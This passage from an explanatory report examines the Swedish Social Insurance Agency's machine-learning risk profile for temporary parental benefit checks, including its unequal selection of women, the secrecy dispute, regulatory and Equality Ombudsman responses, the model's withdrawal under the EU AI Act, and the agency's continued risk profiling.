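Lighthouse Reports compared the estimate with what happened to people the agency suspected. In 2022 the agency's investigators handled 5,520 cases of suspected fraud involving this benefit and referred 1,686 of them, or 30.5 percent, to the police. The next year prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains (probably penalty orders, which a suspect in Sweden can accept without a trial). Convictions and plea bargains together made up 24 percent of the reported outcomes.

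The reporters concluded that the agency's claim of widespread cheating was seriously in doubt. The court figures show how seldom a suspicion ends in proven guilt, which matters to the parents under suspicion. But the figures are much weaker evidence of how much fraud there is, mainly because the agency examines so few applications. If the 2021 sample is representative, parents submitted around 230,000 applications that year with two or more wrong days. Even if all of them had been fraudulent, there would have been few convictions, because the agency could investigate only a few thousand cases.

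A conviction also requires proof that the parent acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and a parent's claim to have mixed up the dates is difficult to disprove. The agency can refuse or reclaim the money without such proof. The figures also do not include acquittals, so they do not show how often courts rejected an accusation.

The number of police reports also depends partly on the investigators. According to Försäkringskassan, ISF found that some investigators reported people more often than others, and that they had trouble applying the guidance on intent and gross negligence. Försäkringskassan expected a new law to take effect on 1 July 2026. The agency would then report only serious offences or cases with special reasons, and handle the rest with administrative penalties. That would reduce convictions even if parents cheated as much as before.

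Other evidence suggests that deliberate overuse does exist. The researchers who tested warning letters in the 2006 experiment thought that most of the overuse they found was deliberate. But the experiment is too old to confirm a figure of SEK 800 million for 2021. Parents clearly receive a lot of money they are not entitled to, but nobody has measured how much of it they claim deliberately.

### The argument for secrecy

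The agency's final argument is that details about the model would help people avoid detection. It told Computer Weekly that the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm had upheld this position in case 7804-23. The argument is reasonable for the code and the input variables. A cheat who knows which pattern of claims a model reacts to can change that pattern, which makes the model less accurate.

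The argument is much weaker for results broken down by group. A man who learns that the model picks women more often knows that his own risk is lower, but he can do little else with that information because he cannot change his sex or place of birth. The agency declined to explain to Lighthouse Reports how such results would help anyone escape a check. ISF had already published group results for this model in 2018.

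Secrecy also makes unequal treatment harder to discover. According to Lighthouse Reports, parents do not know that an algorithm picked them, so they have little reason to suspect that it treated them differently. Asked whether the agency should be more open, Viseth replied, "I don't think we need to be." Six months later, Försäkringskassan warned in its report to the government that when people do not understand what an AI system does, discrimination may go unnoticed and the public may find it harder to exercise its democratic rights.

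## Amnesty, the government and the data protection authority

After the reports of November 2024, critics of the model could put public pressure on the agency, ask the government to step in, or turn to the authorities that enforce data protection and discrimination law. The critics all started from Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the 2017 data.

### Amnesty's demand

In *Sweden* (2024), a press release of 27 November, Amnesty International called on Försäkringskassan to stop using the system immediately. It argued that the model violated the rights to social security, equality and non-discrimination, and privacy. It warned of a scandal like the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people, mostly from low-income families, of fraud. The Swedish data show that some groups were checked more than others, but they don't show false accusations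 on that scale.

Amnesty had reviewed the reporters' method and analysis, and its claims about unequal treatment rest on their figures, so it is not an independent source for the disparities. It added one detail about the 2020 warning from the agency's data protection officer, saying the officer thought the agency had no legal basis for profiling people and was therefore breaching the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

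Amnesty also cited the EU's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some that authorities use to decide on benefits, and bans certain systems as "social scoring". But Amnesty conceded that it could not tell which category the Swedish model fell into, because the agency kept the model's workings secret and the ban was vaguely worded. It based its demand on the right to equality instead.

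The organisation had no power to enforce that demand. It made a public appeal in Sweden, whereas the month before it had joined fourteen other groups in asking France's highest administrative court to stop a similar scoring system.

Amnesty International's yearly review, *The State of the World's Human Rights; Sweden 2025*, notes that the agency had stopped using the model and states as fact that the algorithms had discriminated. ISF found in 2018 that the model failed its test of equal treatment. But no court has ruled that the model broke the law, and neither have the authorities that enforce the GDPR and the Discrimination Act.

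### The minister's answer

Isabell Mixter, a Left Party member of parliament, asked Anna Tenje, the minister for older people and social insurance, whether she planned any initiatives in response to the repeated reports of flaws in the agency's AI. Tenje announced no new initiatives in her answer of 5 February 2025, which the Swedish parliament published.

Swedish ministers may not tell an agency how to decide an individual case, but the government can give agencies assignments and propose new laws. Tenje pointed out that the government had already ordered Försäkringskassan to report by June 2025 on how it was developing its use of AI, with an analysis of ethical, legal and security risks where relevant. She also pointed to parliament's amendment of chapter 114 of the Social Insurance Code, which gave the agency explicit legal support for using personal data in its controls, including to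 analyse data and select cases.

The amendment partly answers the data protection officer's objection, but only for the period after it took effect, so it does not show that the agency had enough legal support in 2017 or 2020. It also concerns whether the agency may use personal data to choose cases, not whether it may choose women more often than men.

Tenje's main reassurance, which the agency had also given, was that staff always check a flagged case manually before making a decision. Those checks do not address the cases that the model never flagged. She also cited an estimate that the welfare systems wrongly pay out SEK 15–20 billion a year, half of it suspected to be deliberate. That estimate covers far more than temporary parental benefit, for which the agency's own estimate is SEK 1.3 billion.

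Tenje wrote that individuals could complain about discrimination to the Equality Ombudsman, which enforces the Discrimination Act, and that she assumed the agency was applying the law correctly. She did not discuss the disparities or ISF's 2018 finding.

### IMY's inquiry

IMY had more power than either Amnesty or a member of parliament, because the GDPR obliged the agency to answer its questions. It used that power almost seven months after the reports appeared. In IMY's *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the letter of 19 June that opened the case, the authority cited Lighthouse Reports' article and attached a copy. Several of its questions covered ground on which the agency had refused to answer reporters:

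- how the agency selected cases for checks, whether it used AI or another algorithm, and when it had started
- which personal data it used, for what purposes and for how long
- how many people the data covered, and whether they included anyone other than applicants
- whether it combined these data with other information to make the selection
- whether it had carried out the impact assessment described in Article 35 of the GDPR

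Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out an assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. It must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. IMY asked for a copy of any such assessment, which could have shown whether the agency had considered unequal treatment before it used the model.

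If IMY found breaches, it could issue a reprimand, order the agency to make changes or, in some cases, impose a fine. The letter was a first step, and IMY planned to ask more precise questions about legality later. It told the agency to base its answers on current circumstances, so even complete answers might have revealed little about the 2017 version.

The agency's reply arrived on 5 September, two weeks late. The agency confirmed that it had used a machine-learning risk profile, but said it had stopped a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to resume. On 18 November, IMY closed the case because the processing it had intended to examine had ended. IMY did not disclose in its two-page decision how the agency had answered the other questions, or whether an impact assessment existed.

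IMY could still have ruled after the withdrawal, since the GDPR allows a supervisory authority to reprimand an organisation for past breaches. Its decision not to is defensible as a matter of priorities, because the inquiry had barely begun and the system no longer affected new applicants. Måns Lysén, a lawyer at IMY, said that "any risks with the system have ceased", according to Computer Weekly. But parents whom Försäkringskassan had already checked never learned whether it had handled their data lawfully. Försäkringskassan also received no guidance on its other risk profiles, which were outside the inquiry because IMY had limited it to temporary parental benefit.

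### Why the agency withdrew the model

Computer Weekly credited the suspension to IMY's intervention. The timing fits, because Försäkringskassan stopped using the model about six weeks after IMY's letter and before its reply was originally due.

The agency gives a different reason. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the AI Act. In December 2025 the agency told the National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) that it had judged that individual indicators in the model risked breaching a ban in the Act, according to a footnote in the office's report. It still maintained that the model's selections had not disadvantaged people in a way prohibited by the Discrimination Act.

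These two statements are compatible if the agency first stopped the model for a review and then found a problem, but they do not explain the timing. The Act's bans had applied since 2 February 2025, so the agency used the model for roughly six months after they took effect. A slow legal review could explain the delay. IMY's letter may also have led the agency to begin the review, in which case both explanations would be true. The order of events does not establish whether it did, but an internal document showing that the review began before 19 June would support the agency's account.

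The spokesperson also said that the agency now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to give fairly good accuracy. This change better explains why the agency has no plans to bring the model back than why it stopped using it. The agency can now compare a claim with an employer's record for the same day, which its registers did not allow in 2017, so it has less need to estimate risk from a parent's characteristics. It still cannot tell from the data whether the child was ill or at preschool, and the data help little with self-employed parents.

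### The ban on social scoring

In its reply to the auditors, the agency did not say which ban it was worried about, but in a later report it singled out the ban on social scoring as a limit on its risk profiles. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment. The treatment must be unjustified, out of proportion to the person's behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

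The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret this wording. They are not legally binding, according to a Commission official cited in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the guidelines permit fraud detection that has a clearly defined purpose and follows EU and national law, provided that any unfavourable treatment is justified and proportionate. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, gives an example of a prohibited use in *Prohibited practices*: a welfare agency that uses unrelated data, such as ethnic origin or skin colour, to estimate how likely recipients of household allowances are to commit fraud.

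The Swedish model was therefore not illegal merely because it scored parents for risk, and its legality depends largely on the data it used. Earlier errors in claims for the same benefit are closely related to the purpose of a check, while using a parent's country of birth would be far harder to defend. The agency has not said which indicators it was concerned about, so its statement is not evidence that the model used ethnic origin.

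The agency's concern is still hard to reconcile with what it told reporters in 2024, that being selected was not a disadvantage. If selection had no unfavourable consequences, the ban could not apply. But the agency may just have been cautious about a new law that courts had not yet interpreted.

### High-risk duties postponed to December 2027

The Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Whether this covers a model that only selects applications for checks is debatable. If it does, the developer has to manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias and make human oversight possible. A public authority also has to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

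None of these duties applied while the agency was using the model. Tenje expected the Act to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed the high-risk duties for benefit systems to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already in use have longer to comply if their design does not change significantly, and the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 for such systems. The amendments left the social scoring ban in place and, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, rolled back nothing already in force.

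The same regulation removes one obstacle to testing for bias. Under the new Article 4a, organisations that develop or use AI may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. For systems outside the high-risk category, the article permits such tests but does not require them. It also bars other parties from accessing this data, so outsiders will still depend on an agency to publish its results.

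The agency did not need this permission to compare women with men, because the GDPR does not class a person's sex as sensitive data.

### Discrimination law without a complainant

Swedish law already prohibits discrimination in social insurance. Direct discrimination would include treating a parent worse because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination occurs when a criterion or procedure looks neutral but puts people of a certain sex or ethnicity, for example, at a particular disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Such a criterion or procedure can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

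Preventing wrong payments is a legitimate aim, and the model found mistakes more often than random checks did. A court would first have to decide whether being checked is a disadvantage. If it is, the agency would have to show that it needed a model that picked women so much more often than men, even though women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. It could defend the higher rate of checks on people with a foreign background more easily, because they probably made more mistakes.

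The Discrimination Act covers sex, transgender identity or expression, ethnicity, religion or other belief, disability, sexual orientation and age. It does not cover income or education, so the disparities by income and education, the two largest in the data, would matter under the Act only if they also put a protected group at a disadvantage.

The Equality Ombudsman can review the agency's decisions for discrimination, unlike those of the police or customs. Soon after the reports, the Ombudsman invited complaints from people who felt the model had discriminated against them. According to Riksrevisionen, nobody complained, and the Ombudsman opened no case.

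The Ombudsman could have investigated on its own initiative, but its representatives told the auditors that this might have taken more resources and would have produced neither redress for an individual nor a precedent. The Ombudsman can bring a case to court only on behalf of someone who consents. Without such a person, an investigation can at most lead to non-binding criticism of the agency. The Ombudsman instead contacted other supervisory authorities about the risks. Riksrevisionen does not name them, so it is unclear whether the contact contributed to IMY's inquiry.

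Complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of inequality. Even a mother who knew that a risk profile had selected her could not tell whether it would have selected a man with the same record. Seeing the pattern requires comparing many cases, and the agency holds the data needed to do that.

From 2022 to 2024, the Ombudsman received only 41 complaints of ethnic discrimination concerning social insurance, unemployment insurance and student aid at the 92 agencies that the auditors covered. It investigated none of them. Across all 92 agencies, it had 20 investigations into ethnic discrimination between January 2022 and June 2025, most of them about how staff treated people. Fourteen ended without criticism, two closed without a ruling on the substance and four were still open.

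The Swedish National Audit Office recommended that the Ombudsman consider using its powers even when there is no individual victim, for example by starting its own investigations. In *Uppdrag om stöd i myndigheters arbete med att undersöka och hantera risker*, a decision of 4 June 2026, the government gave the Ombudsman the milder task of helping agencies, including Försäkringskassan, examine risks of ethnic discrimination in their work, among them risks from AI. The government set aside up to SEK 1 million for 2026 and wants a final report by March 2028.

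In *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (20 August 2026), the government agreed that agencies' weak preventive work creates a clear risk that discrimination will go unnoticed. It then declared the audit report closed. The Ombudsman's new task is advice and exchange of experience, with no added supervisory powers. The task covers only ethnic discrimination, although the evidence against this model is strongest for women.

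### Profiling since the withdrawal

Försäkringskassan gave up one risk profile but continued to use risk profiling. In *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, a report to the government dated 9 March 2026, the agency describes risk profiles as an integrated part of its work after more than ten years of use.

One profile now in operation compares the agency's sickness benefit payments with employers' monthly declarations of what they paid each employee. The agency can then check cases where someone received wages and sickness benefit for the same period and the amounts are inconsistent. Each check starts from a discrepancy in the person's own records, which a caseworker can explain and the person can dispute. This is an improvement on a score that measures how closely someone resembles people who made mistakes before. It does not guarantee equal treatment, because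 people with irregular hours or several employers may have more discrepancies without doing anything wrong.

The agency is also running a pilot project aimed at a small group, after an analysis suggested that 8 percent account for 80 percent of deliberate wrong payments. The pilot combines risk-based selection with network analysis, which looks for links between people or cases. The agency reports that the pilot has led to larger repayment demands and a higher share of police reports than its ordinary controls.

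Concentrating on serious fraud could spare many parents who entered the wrong hours. But the agency doesn't explain what the 8 percent is a share of, or how it established that the payments were deliberate. Police reports are also a weak measure of success, because they record the agency's suspicions rather than a court's findings.

New legislation may allow more of this work. A government inquiry, in its final report *Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (SOU 2025:108), proposed a broad provision on the purposes for which the agency may process personal data, along with other changes to chapter 114 and the secrecy law. The agency supports the broad provision and several of the other changes. It also thinks the inquiry underestimated how much complicated benefit rules hinder automation and data sharing.

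ISF returned to the subject of AI in a review it started on its own initiative in 2024. According to Försäkringskassan (2026), the review looked at the conditions for digitalisation in social insurance and made no recommendations to the agency.

Much of the protection against another unequal model therefore depends on the agency's own tests. The agency told Riksrevisionen that it examines profiles before using them and removes or adjusts indicators that could lead to discrimination, but that limited case law sometimes makes it hard to judge which indicators those are. It was also still developing a method for detecting indirect discrimination in profiles already in use. Yet in 2024 it had confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it used a procedure for comparing the people a model picks with a random sample. Riksrevisionen does not say how the new method relates to that procedure, or whether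 anyone had applied the procedure to the profiles now in use.
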